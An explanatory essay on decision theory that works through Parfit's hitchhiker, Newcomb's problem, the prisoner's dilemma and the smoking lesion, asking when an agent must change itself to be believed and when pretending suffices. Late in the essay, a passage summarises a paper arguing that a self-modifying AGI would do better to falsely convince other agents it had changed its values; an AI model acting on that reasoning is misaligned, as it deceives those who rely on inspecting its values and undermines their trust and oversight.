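# Convincing others that you do not follow your decision theory, and when that requires changing yourself

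## Decision theories and the value of being believed

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory about a traveller who needs someone to believe a promise that he will later have no reason to keep. His car has broken down in a desert, and he will die there unless a passing driver takes him to town. She will take him only if she believes he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to her. Nobody can make him pay once he is there. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, he cares only about his own gain, and the driver is very good at telling when people lie. If he would keep the money once he was safe, she will probably see that and drive on. The general questions are what an agent can gain by convincing others that it decides differently from how it really does, and when it can convince them only by changing how it decides.

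The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which tells it in the first person and without the figures. Parfit offers the only other driver in the desert a great reward, payable at his home, but a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, so he knows that he would break the promise. The other driver can tell that he is lying, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) added the sums of money and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both people are perfectly selfish and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces.

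Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep his promise, even though making that decision would be good for him. The traveller knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, and that he never does what is worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and a person cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. He could decide to pay only if he believed that he would not remain never self-denying, so he must change before he can promise honestly.

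### Three theories and the hitchhiker

A decision theory is a rule for determining which act is rational, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. In all three theories relevant here, an act's score is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. The rational act is the one with the highest score. The theories differ in what they mean by "if the agent performs the act".

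Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation and treats everything the act cannot affect as fixed. The agent uses the probability P(outcome | do(act)), where "do" means setting the act from outside and updating only what is causally downstream of it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act), and so chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on performing it.

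Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory (UDT), is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. It focuses on the agent's decision procedure, the process or program that turns its information into acts. Someone who predicts the agent well has, in effect, a working model of that procedure. An FDT agent chooses the output that is best given that every copy or prediction of its procedure has the same output. Choosing this way involves asking what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, counts this among the theory's serious problems. In the simple cases below, though, it is clear which answer FDT's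 defenders intend.

Suppose the driver has taken the traveller to town, and count death in the desert as $0. At the cash machine, a CDT traveller values paying at $999,000 and not paying at $1,000,000. Nothing he does now can cause him to be back in the desert, so he keeps the money. An EDT traveller also keeps it, because he can already see that he is in town, so paying would give him no further evidence that he got the ride and would leave him $1,000 poorer.

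The FDT traveller asks what his procedure should do in this situation, bearing in mind that the driver's judgement in the desert depended on the answer. Take her 99% accuracy to mean that she trusts 99 in 100 of those who would pay and 1 in 100 of those who would not. Then the sums are:

- Paying: 0.99 × $999,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010
- Refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

So he pays, though he is already safe and the driver cannot punish him. The same two figures are also what each kind of traveller can expect while still in the desert. Those who follow CDT or EDT can expect $10,000, because the driver predicts that they would not pay the $1,000 and leaves nearly all of them to die.

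### Newcomb's problem

CDT and EDT recommend the same choice in the hitchhiker case but different choices in Newcomb's problem, an older case that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would one-box, and left it empty if the prediction was that she would two-box.

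A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot affect p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p may be. She takes both boxes, and since the predictor can follow this reasoning too, she usually finds $1,000. For an EDT agent the choice is evidence about the contents:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
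- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. An FDT agent gets the same two figures by supposing that the prediction varies with the output of her decision procedure, and also takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value by either calculation as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. The EDT agent now takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does, because her choice no longer tells her anything about the contents. The FDT agent still leaves the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this version has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Subtracting $1,000 from every payoff in the transparent problem gives exactly the hitchhiker's payoffs.

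The usual objection to CDT is that its followers end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, which suggests that they choose badly. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, since the million is already either in the box or not, and anyone who leaves the $1,000 throws it away. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a contest can reward a bad theory, for example by paying people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They deny that Newcomb's problem does this, because the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however the agent arrives at it. Schwarz replies that it depends on what one compares. If two people face the same full transparent box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. The one-boxer's advantage is that she faces a full box to begin with.

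Neutral premises probably cannot settle this dispute about the word "rational", and the traveller may not need it settled. Both sides can agree that, once in town, he will have more money if he doesn't pay, and that in the desert he would have been far better off as someone who would pay.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about his own payoff. The version in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

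| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. A CDT agent's expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

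EDT and FDT agents also defect against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to their own. If the other player is an exact copy, a CDT agent still defects, because it holds the copy's choice fixed. An FDT agent cooperates, because it reasons that both players run the same procedure and so can only get 2 each or 1 each. EDT on its standard reading also favours cooperating, because the agent's cooperation would be strong evidence that the copy cooperates too.

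In this game, as in the hitchhiker case, each player wants the other to cooperate but has a reason not to cooperate himself when the time comes. If one player's choice depends on what he expects the other to do, the other benefits from looking like a cooperator.

### Theory, disposition, belief and act

The story of the traveller who dies because he follows CDT conflates four things: the theory he follows; his disposition, which is what he would actually do in a given situation, whether or not it arises; the driver's belief about that disposition; and what the traveller does at the cash machine, if he gets there.

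A person's theory and disposition often match, but they need not. Someone might be convinced that paying is irrational and still pay, out of habit or upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes such a position, in which a person can hold that two-boxing is the rational act and also think it rational to cultivate, beforehand, a disposition to one-box. A disposition can also affect what happens to a person without his ever acting on it. The traveller whom the driver leaves behind never refuses to pay, since he never reaches town. He dies because the driver believes, correctly, that he would not have paid. The driver could also have been wrong, as he is about one traveller in a hundred.

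Setting belief against disposition gives the following outcomes for the traveller:

| | He would pay | He would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Driver believes he will pay | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Driver does not believe it | $0 | $0 |

The driver's choice depends only on whether she believes the traveller will pay. She has no interest in decision theory, and he pays or refuses too late to influence her. His disposition affects her choice only as far as she can detect it. Being believed is worth about a thousand times what he would save by refusing to pay. Schwarz makes the same point in passing about a blackmail victim who would be better off if he were "(known to be) irrational", since knowing this would deter the blackmailer.

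### Why change at all?

The traveller does best in the top right cell of the table, where the driver trusts him and he then keeps his money. An agent that could convince the driver it would pay, without changing its decision theory, would get the ride and keep the $1,000. This makes it puzzling that so many authors conclude that a CDT agent in such a position should change itself.

Some decision theories tell an agent to stop following them. Parfit considers a person who is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. If being this way makes his life go worse and he can change, the self-interest theory itself implies that it would be irrational for him to stay that way. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that will soon be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, it can rewrite its decision procedure.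 If it leaves the procedure alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and it will get 2. By CDT's own standard it should rewrite itself, because doing so causes the copy to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares count such advice against CDT, since they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Parfit does not think such advice counts against a theory in general. On the self-interest theory, the aim is for one's life to go well and being rational is at most a means to that, so it is not incoherent to give up being rational when it no longer serves that aim.

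Self-modification here means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own theory, preferences or procedure, so that it later acts differently than it otherwise would. Parfit's traveller, for example, could become trustworthy without changing his mind about what is rational. Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about, since someone with a strong enough sense of pride, or enough concern for other people, will refuse threats or cooperate while still following CDT.

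An outside commitment, such as a contract or a deposit, changes an agent's options or payoffs without changing how it decides. Suppose the traveller hands the driver a watch worth $2,000 to him, which she will return when he pays. Refusing now leaves him with $998,000 and paying with $999,000, so a CDT traveller pays, and the driver can work this out. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that CDT and EDT agents would do better in the hitchhiker problem if they could bind themselves like this. The traveller has no way to do so in the standard version, which is one reason discussions of the problem move so quickly to changing himself.

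The other reason is that the driver is good at detecting lies. Suppose the traveller could become a payer by deciding to, before she looks at him. The change would cause her to trust him with probability 0.99, which raises his expectation from $10,000 to $989,010, so a CDT traveller would make it. Now suppose he could instead pretend to be a payer, and that this would deceive her with probability b. He would then expect b × $1,000,000, so pretending is better than changing only if b is above roughly 0.989. With this driver, b is 0.01. Parfit's traveller "cannot lie convincingly", so for him b is zero.

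In another of Parfit's cases, a man changes himself, but it is less clear that he had to. An armed robber threatens to shoot the man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man expects that the robber may kill them all even if he does. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, then tells the robber to go ahead. The robber can see that threats no longer work on him. Parfit uses the case to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. But the robber gives up because he believes threats won't work, and a good enough actor might have convinced him of that without the drug. However, Parfit's robber also tortures the man, and few actors could keep up the pretence under torture.

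## Being reasoned about and having one's mind read

If the robber in Parfit's story could scan the man's brain and work out what he would do under threat, pretending would be useless. What an agent must change to be believed depends on how the other party forms beliefs about the agent.

In a 2014 LessWrong comment, collected in *All of dankane's Comments + Replies*, dankane wrote that "there's a difference between reasoning about your mind and actually reading your mind". A CDT agent will sometimes gain by convincing others that it does not follow CDT. According to dankane, it can normally do this by behaving in whatever way produces that belief, and it has to modify itself only if others can actually read its mind.

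### Where the belief comes from

Outside inference means forming a belief about an agent from words, conduct, incentives or general knowledge, without access to its decision procedure. Suppose a shopkeeper reads a letter from a stranger and then decides whether to give him credit. What he chooses to write affects her belief about him, and her belief determines whether she gives him credit. Whether he pays a month later is a separate choice that has no effect on the letter or her belief, and he can write a reassuring letter whether or not he is going to pay. CDT handles this situation easily because writing the letter is an act that causally affects what the shopkeeper believes.

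Inspection means forming a belief from the decision procedure itself, by reading, copying or simulating it. Suppose the customer is a computer program, and the shopkeeper runs a copy of it to see whether it pays its bills. The diagram is now a fork, with one arrow from the program to the shopkeeper's belief and another from the program to the later payment. There is still no arrow from the payment to the belief, because the belief came first. But as long as the copy cannot tell that it is being tested, the program cannot pay in the test and refuse in reality. A CDT program would treat the shopkeeper's belief as fixed when the bill arrived, and so would not pay. The shopkeeper sees this when she runs the copy, and she refuses credit.

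Reading a blush or a tone of voice lies between reasoning about someone and reading his mind. Parfit's traveller chooses his words, and they influence the driver's belief through a causal chain he controls, as the letter does. His blush is involuntary. It comes from his knowledge that he will keep the money, and the reasoning behind that knowledge would also lead him to keep it, so the blush and the choice form a fork. If the driver is sensible, she gives more weight to his face than to his promise. She still sees only a symptom of his decision procedure, and that symptom may be faint or misleading.

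### Words, plan or procedure

To tell these situations apart, one can take the other party's belief and ask whether it would have been different under each of three changes to the agent:

1. The agent changes only its words, along with anything else it does for show. It still intends to act as before.
2. The agent changes only its plan. It sincerely settles on a different act, but its values and its way of deciding stay the same.
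3. The agent changes its whole procedure, which includes its values as well as its decision theory.

If the other party's belief depends only on what the agent says, the agent can get the benefit of that belief without changing anything else, as the stranger with the letter can. If the belief depends on what the agent actually plans to do, pretending fails and the agent must really intend the act. That may be easy, or it may be impossible unless the agent changes itself, as it was for Parfit's traveller. If only a new decision procedure would change the belief, the agent has to modify itself or give up the benefit.

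An inspector who reads a program can work out whether it will still follow a plan stored in its memory when the time comes, so the stored plan alone does not convince her. If the program always gives the same output for the same information, lastingly changing its plan requires changing either the information or the program.

Self-modification can help only if it would change the other party's belief, and sometimes none of the three changes would. A lender who refuses everyone under 25 has a belief about young borrowers, and a young borrower cannot change it by lying, resolving to repay or becoming more honest. Nor can a program change a prediction that someone has already made from an old copy of it.

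### The job interview

The comments on LessWrong responded to *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), an essay by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*. Soares argued that situations like Newcomb's problem make up most of social life. People form impressions of one another at first sight. They pick up microexpressions, brief facial movements that people mostly cannot control, and have gut feelings about who is trustworthy. These impressions are often wrong, as the success of con-men shows. But Soares thinks they only have to be correlated with the truth to cause trouble for CDT, because a CDT agent ignores any connection between its act and other people's beliefs unless the act causes those beliefs.

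Some of his examples are weaker than others. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each one according to his model of what would appeal to them. He describes this as putting them in Newcomblike scenarios, but it looks more like ordinary outside inference. He had presumably learned their tastes from what they said and did, so a team lead who wanted a different pitch could have got one by talking differently beforehand.

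Soares's example of a job interview fits his argument better. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether he then acts boldly or timidly. If he comes across as shy, he gets nothing for acting timidly, and if he acts boldly the interviewers laugh at him, which is as bad as losing $10. Soares stipulates that a candidate who knows he will be timid will look shy, and that one who knows he will be bold will look confident.

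Let p be the candidate's probability, once he is in the room, that he has made a good impression. By CDT's reckoning his two options are worth:

- Timid: p × $100,000
- Bold: p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $10

Acting timidly is better by (1 − p) × $10, so he does it unless he is certain he has made a good impression. If he knows beforehand that he will reason like this, he arrives looking shy and does not get the job, losing $100,000 to avoid a possible $10 embarrassment. A candidate who had committed to being bold would have been hired.

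By the three-part test, words alone do not help this candidate, since saying that he feels confident would not make him look it, but a sincere plan does. Soares adds that a CDT agent who saw the interview coming would commit to boldness in advance, but would have to use something other than causal reasoning in the interview itself to carry this out. That does not quite follow from his numbers. A candidate who is certain that he will be bold is also certain to look confident, so for him p is 1 and he loses nothing by being bold. CDT then gives him no reason either to abandon his plan or to keep it, and the slightest doubt about the impression he has made would lead him to choose timidity. The hitchhiker is worse off in this respect, because keeping his promise costs him $1,000 even if he is sure that the driver believed him.

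### The smoking lesion

dankane objected that the essay's definition was far too general. In its original wording, a problem was Newcomblike whenever knowledge of the agent's decision leaked into the environment, and this knowledge only had to be correlated with what the agent eventually did. That definition also covers the smoking lesion problem, in which CDT's advice seems to be right.

In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without it get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot find out whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Philosophers have discussed many such medical cases, partly because opinions about Newcomb's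 original problem are so divided. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz calls them the most famous attempt to find realistic examples where intuitions are clearer, though he doesn't think it matters much whether Newcomb problems could easily arise in a world like ours.

A CDT agent smokes. She either has the lesion or does not, and in both cases smoking leaves her $1,000 better off. On its standard reading, EDT advises against smoking. Suppose for simplicity that everybody with the lesion smokes and nobody without it does. Then the expected values conditional on each act are:

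- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

These are exactly the figures for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. But refraining seems pointless here, because it doesn't protect the agent from cancer and deprives her of something she enjoys.

The causal diagrams have the same shape too. The lesion leads to both smoking and cancer, just as the decision procedure leads to both the prediction and the choice. The two problems therefore differ in whether the common cause is the agent's way of deciding, as in Newcomb's problem, or a condition of her arteries.

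Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two offers to a CDT agent. One would bind her to take only one box, starting before the predictor predicts her choice. The other would bind her not to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first, because it would make the million more likely to be there, and reject the second, because it would not improve her chance of survival. A causal decision theorist can accept this comparison without giving up CDT, since it concerns whether changing the agent early enough would change how things turn out for her.

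FDT makes the same distinction but applies it to the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call two physical systems subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function. For example, two calculators working out 6288 + 1048 will both display 7336, and neither has to affect the other. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because one would still be pink if the other had been green. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends subjunctively on the agent's decision, but the cancer in the smoking lesion problem does not, so an FDT agent takes one box and smokes.

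Soares agreed with dankane and amended his essay. The definition in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* now also requires that the agent would have leaked different information if it had been going to act differently. This excludes the lesion, but it also makes the essay's main claim harder to establish. Showing that faces are correlated with conduct is no longer enough, because one has to show that a person's face would have been different if he had been going to decide differently.

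### Signs of a plan and signs of a value

dankane thought that Soares had not shown this for trustworthiness, and described a model in which it is false. A person's values influence what he says, and what he says influences how others see him. His values also influence how he acts. Someone who values being trustworthy does not talk much about the danger of being a sucker, so people trust him, and he also keeps his word. In this model, values are at the top of the fork. If an untrustworthy person decides to keep his word on one occasion, he will not look any more trustworthy for it, and he will have given something up for nothing. He is in the position of someone who gives up smoking because of the lesion.

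The job interview comes out differently on the same assumption. dankane suggests that whether a candidate seems confident may depend on how much he minds being laughed at, and not on what he believes he is going to do. For a candidate who does mind, the results are:

| | His manner shows what he plans to do | His manner shows how much he fears ridicule |
|---|---|---|
| He plans to be timid | $0 | $0 |
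| He plans to be bold | $100,000 | −$10 |

If his manner shows his fear, resolving to be bold makes things slightly worse, and he can get the job only if he stops being afraid. An untrustworthy CDT agent is in the same position, and dankane accepts that such an agent would modify itself if it could. However, it would need to change its values but not its decision theory.

Words may also be enough, even in this model, if a person can talk as though he had values he doesn't hold. Spies do this for long periods. dankane gives several reasons why it may be uncommon. Keeping up a front all the time is exhausting, and lying consistently takes a lot of thought. The best way to lie consistently may be to simulate having the other values, and a person who does that for long enough may end up with them. For example, people who want to become more confident are often told to start by pretending that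 they are.

Soares has two acquaintances whose situation could fit either account. Both are unreliable, and both blame bad luck when they lose jobs and other people make few allowances for them. Each time they let somebody down, they think they are making the best available choice and that only a sucker would do otherwise. Soares says in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that neither can act unreliably while appearing reliable, and that both would gain by actually becoming trustworthy. That is probably true, but it does not tell us whether each of them needs a different decision theory, different values or better habits, since a change in any of these might make him both be and look more reliable.

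When dankane claimed that only mind-reading makes self-modification necessary, the commenter A1987dM answered that "Humans are not perfect deceivers." dankane asked in reply whether people fail to deceive because others can read their minds, or because they have emotional responses that they cannot suppress and that correlate with their thoughts. His example was a terrorist who would try to bring down any aeroplane he was on, given the opportunity. Because the terrorist is easy to read, airport security would realise that he was up to something and stop him from flying.

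Suppose this man wants to take a flight only to get somewhere. Telling the officers that he means no harm won't help. If they notice nervousness about an attack he has planned for today, he might get through on a day when he has no such plan. If they notice his hatred, he will look the same whatever he has planned. And since he would attack if he had the chance, he may not be able to plan a peaceful flight at all. He knows that he would change his mind on board, just as Parfit's traveller knows that he would keep his money. To be allowed to fly, he would probably have to stop wanting to bring down aeroplanes. The officers have seen only his face and manner, not his decision procedure. So dankane's claim seems too strong, unless reading a man's face counts as reading his mind. Signs that an agent cannot suppress can also make self-modification necessary.

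### What counts as reading a mind

In the same comments, dankane defines mind-reading as any situation where the scenario an agent faces depends directly on which program it is running "and not merely upon what that program outputs". Newcomb's problem is a good test of this definition, because its predictor is the standard example of a mind-reader. Suppose one person takes one box because she follows FDT, and another follows CDT but takes one box because he is too proud to grab at $1,000. The predictor expects the same choice from both and fills the box for both. They run different programs but get the same treatment, so by this definition the predictor has not read either person's mind.

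The definition therefore does not fit the claim dankane wanted to make with it. A CDT agent who will meet Newcomb's predictor next week, and has no outside way to bind itself, cannot get the million by talking. It has to become an agent that will take one box. So some situations require a real change even though the outcome depends only on the program's output. Another commenter in the discussion, one_forward, made the related point that someone who can simulate an agent can predict its choices without knowing what algorithm produces them, and that Newcomb's problem requires only this ability.

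The difficulty arises because the definition concerns what the other party responds to, while inspection concerns what she has access to. A predictor may read every line of a program and care only about whether it will take one box. Someone may also pay an agent for the program itself, as in dankane's example of a person who gives $1,000 to anybody who is a CDT agent. If an agent wants to be paid for not following CDT, regardless of what it chooses, it must actually stop following CDT. A CDT program could satisfy Newcomb's predictor by adding one exception, so that it takes one box in this problem and otherwise decides as before. That is still self-modification, but it is a much smaller change than adopting a new theory.

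### The old writings and the face

Vaniver, another commenter on Soares's essay, compared two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is Paul Ekman, the psychologist who is also the driver in Yudkowsky's telling of the hitchhiker story. In the first version, Ekman reads everything the agent has written about decision theory up to a certain date, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses afterwards. In the second, Ekman watches the agent's face while the agent decides which of two buttons to press, and he predicts the choice without seeing the buttons or the agent's finger. His prediction is likely but not certain to be right in both versions. In the second, the agent cannot control its face well enough to hide its choice.

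Vaniver thought that the two versions call for different responses, because the agent's present thoughts can influence Ekman only if he is watching. CDT can agree. With the old writings, nothing the agent thinks or does now can alter what it wrote, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. With the face, deciding on one box causes a certain expression, and the expression causes Ekman to fill the box. If he is right 70% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, then even by CDT's reckoning the values are:

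- One-boxing: 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000
- Two-boxing: 0.3 × $1,001,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $301,000

So a CDT agent can take one box here without modifying itself, if we treat the decision and the movement of the finger as a single act. If the agent could settle on one box, wait for Ekman's prediction and then press the other button, CDT would recommend doing so. But an agent that knew it would switch would not really have settled on one box, and its face might well show that.

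An FDT agent also takes one box when Ekman watches its face. For Yudkowsky and Soares, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so FDT counts this connection, as CDT does. When Ekman relies on the agent's old essays instead, FDT's recommendation depends on how he uses them. If he works out from the essays how the agent reasons, and it still reasons that way, his prediction depends on the output of the procedure it is now running. An FDT agent then takes one box, even if the essays make Ekman only slightly more accurate than someone guessing. If he has merely noticed that people who write long sentences tend to take both boxes, the connection is like the colour of the calculators, and an FDT agent takes both boxes too. Ekman might be equally accurate either way, so an FDT agent cannot decide from his record alone.

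Vaniver concluded that people draw the causal diagram wrongly in such problems, and that CDT uses the diagram correctly. Soares largely agreed that the right diagram would lead to the right choice. He added that it would need connections most people would not call causal, such as the one between an agent and an accurate model of it.

The agent whose old writings Ekman reads once had some influence over him. If it had known years ago that he would read its essays, it could have convinced him just by praising one-boxing in all of them, and then taken both boxes.

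## Misleading others in a single encounter

A writer who praises one-boxing for years and then takes both boxes can leave with $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than a sincere one-boxer gets. The stranded traveller can do something similar if the driver can judge him only by his words. Suppose he texts her, so she cannot see him blush or hear his voice. Suppose also that they will never meet again and nobody else will hear how he treated her, so he has no reputation to protect.

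### The false promise

A CDT traveller knows in advance that he will keep the money once he is in town, but in the desert he still has to choose what to write. Suppose the driver comes with probability t if the traveller promises to pay, and does not come otherwise. Promising is worth t × $1,000,000, and saying nothing is worth $0. The promise causes the ride, so under CDT the value of the ride counts in favour of promising, and he loses nothing by breaking the promise later. So he promises to pay, knowing that he won't. Parfit's traveller could not decide to pay, because he knew that he would not do it, but a person can decide to write a sentence that he knows is false.

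Now suppose the traveller also has a pill that would make him keep his promises. The driver would receive the same message whether or not the traveller had taken it, so t would be the same, and the traveller's expected value with the pill would be t × $999,000. If t is 0.9, he expects $900,000 as a deceiver and $899,100 as a promise-keeper. The deceiver ends up $1,000 ahead whenever the driver comes, so CDT advises him not to take the pill, even if it is free.

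David Gauthier argued that it is in people's interests to be trustworthy, because others would exclude them from useful agreements that they intended to break. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that it would be better still for people to appear trustworthy but be prepared to break a promise whenever that would benefit them. He also thought it would be best to appear to be someone who always carries out his own threats and ignores other people's, without really being like that. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent for this, since they cannot always hide their intentions while they negotiate. That may be true of people who meet face to face, but it does not help a driver who has only a text message to go on.

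Agents that can rewrite themselves have the same reason to pretend. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could change its utility function, which represents how much it values each outcome. They argue that it would usually want to do so only if it expected to do better by its old utility function, it cared how other agents treated it, and those agents could at least partly observe its utility function. The last condition fails if other agents can learn what the AGI values only from what it tells them. Even when all three conditions hold, Miller and colleagues think the AGI would do better to convince others falsely that it had changed, because a real change would sometimes lead it to do things that its old utility function ranks lower. They expect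 other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is difficult to fake.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

An agent can also profit from what others believe without telling them anything. Soares's earlier essay, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, began from the claim that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter described a population in which CDT agents do better than everyone else. Its members, 99% of whom follow UDT and 1% CDT, play one-off prisoner's dilemmas against strangers, and nobody can tell who follows which theory.

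The payoffs can be the ones used earlier: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A UDT agent reasons that 99 out of 100 opponents will do whatever it does, because they decide in the same way. Its two options are worth:

- Cooperating: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98
- Defecting: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.00

So the UDT agents cooperate. A CDT agent defects for the usual reason and averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98.

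If everyone could recognise the CDT agents, the UDT agents would still cooperate with one another, but they would have no reason to cooperate with someone who was going to defect regardless. The averages in the two situations are:

| | Nobody can recognise CDT agents | Everyone can recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| UDT agent | 1.98 | 1.99 |

A CDT agent therefore gains 1.98 points per game by being mistaken for a UDT agent. A UDT agent loses only 0.01 points per game by not recognising CDT agents, so it would give up very little of its score for a test that could identify them.

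If an unrecognised CDT agent turned itself into a UDT agent, its average would fall from 2.98 to 1.98. If others could recognise its theory and would notice the change, its average would rise from 1.00 to 1.99. So in this population, Soares's claim about self-modification is right only if the agents can see how the others decide.

Nobody here has a false belief. Every UDT agent knows that each stranger it meets has a 1% chance of following CDT. The CDT agent benefits because the others cannot tell it apart from the rest.

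In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, treats this kind of case as a puzzle. An important argument for UDT had been that agents with other theories would want to become more like UDT agents, but here a CDT agent would not. One commenter answered that it is always an advantage if others think their choices are linked to yours and you know that they aren't, just as it is an advantage to know that you can get away with cheating. UDT's defenders can add that the UDT agents would get only 1 point each if their way of deciding led them to defect. Both sides can accept that the CDT agent does best by staying as it is, as long as nobody can tell that it is a CDT agent.

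How well an unrecognised CDT agent does depends on how many of the others cooperate. Let u be the share of UDT agents. Cooperating is worth 2u to each of them and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate only if u is more than one half. Above that point, an unrecognised CDT agent averages 3u + (1 − u) = 1 + 2u, one point more than a UDT agent. Below it, everyone defects and gets 1. If more successful agents had more offspring, the CDT agents would multiply until they had ended the cooperation they benefited from. Nothing in the example prevents this. The UDT agents might also stop cooperating earlier if they thought someone was adding CDT agents to the population to exploit them.

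### What the driver can work out

The driver in the desert can reason about numbers too. Suppose that the trip costs her $100, that she cares only about money, and that a promise-keeper will pay her $1,000. Let k be the share of keepers among the travellers who get stranded there. Keepers promise to pay because they want the ride and mean to pay for it, and deceivers send the same message because they want the ride. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a traveller is a keeper, given that he has promised, is:

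P(keeper | promise) = (k × 1) / (k × 1 + (1 − k) × 1) = k

The promise therefore tells her nothing about which kind of traveller he is. If she drives out, she can expect to gain k × $1,000 − $100, so she goes only if k is more than 10%:

| Share of keepers | Her expected gain from going |
|---|---|
| 50% | $400 |
| 30% | $200 |
| 10% | $0 |
| 5% | −$50 |

The driver fetches everyone who promises to pay if 11% of them will keep their word, even though the other 89% will cheat her. If only 9% will, she leaves them all in the desert, including those who would have paid. A deceiver can therefore succeed against a driver who is neither gullible nor mistaken about people. She knows that most of her passengers may be lying, but she goes because the honest ones pay enough to cover the cost of the others.

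She could ask for more money. The share of keepers she needs is her cost divided by the promised payment, so asking for $10,000 would lower it to 1%. But a higher price would not help her tell keepers from deceivers. Deceivers will promise any amount because they are not going to pay it, so only keepers have a reason to refuse. If she asked for more than $1,000,000, every keeper would refuse and only deceivers would promise.

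When there are too few keepers, the false promise stops working, but a CDT traveller still has no reason to become a keeper. His message would look the same, and one more keeper would hardly change the share. For example, if 90 out of 1,000 travellers were keepers, another 11 would have to change before the driver would come. Each traveller would be better off if 11 others changed and he did not. To get the ride without relying on others to change, he needs to offer something the driver can check, such as a deposit.

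### When talk is cheap

Economists call communication cheap talk when it costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that a sensible listener takes words in their usual meaning and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe them. They reject both the argument some have made that cheap talk is never credible and the assumption others have made that it reliably leads people to good outcomes.

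They propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker is going to do. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if the listener's believing it would give the speaker a reason to do what he said. Three of their examples can be compared with the traveller's promise:

| Statement | Self-signalling? | Self-committing? |
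|---|---|---|
| Telling a friend which restaurant one is going to, when both want to eat together | Yes | Yes |
| Telling a fellow hunter that one will hunt stag | No | Yes |
| Promising to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | No | No |
| The traveller's promise to pay | No | No |

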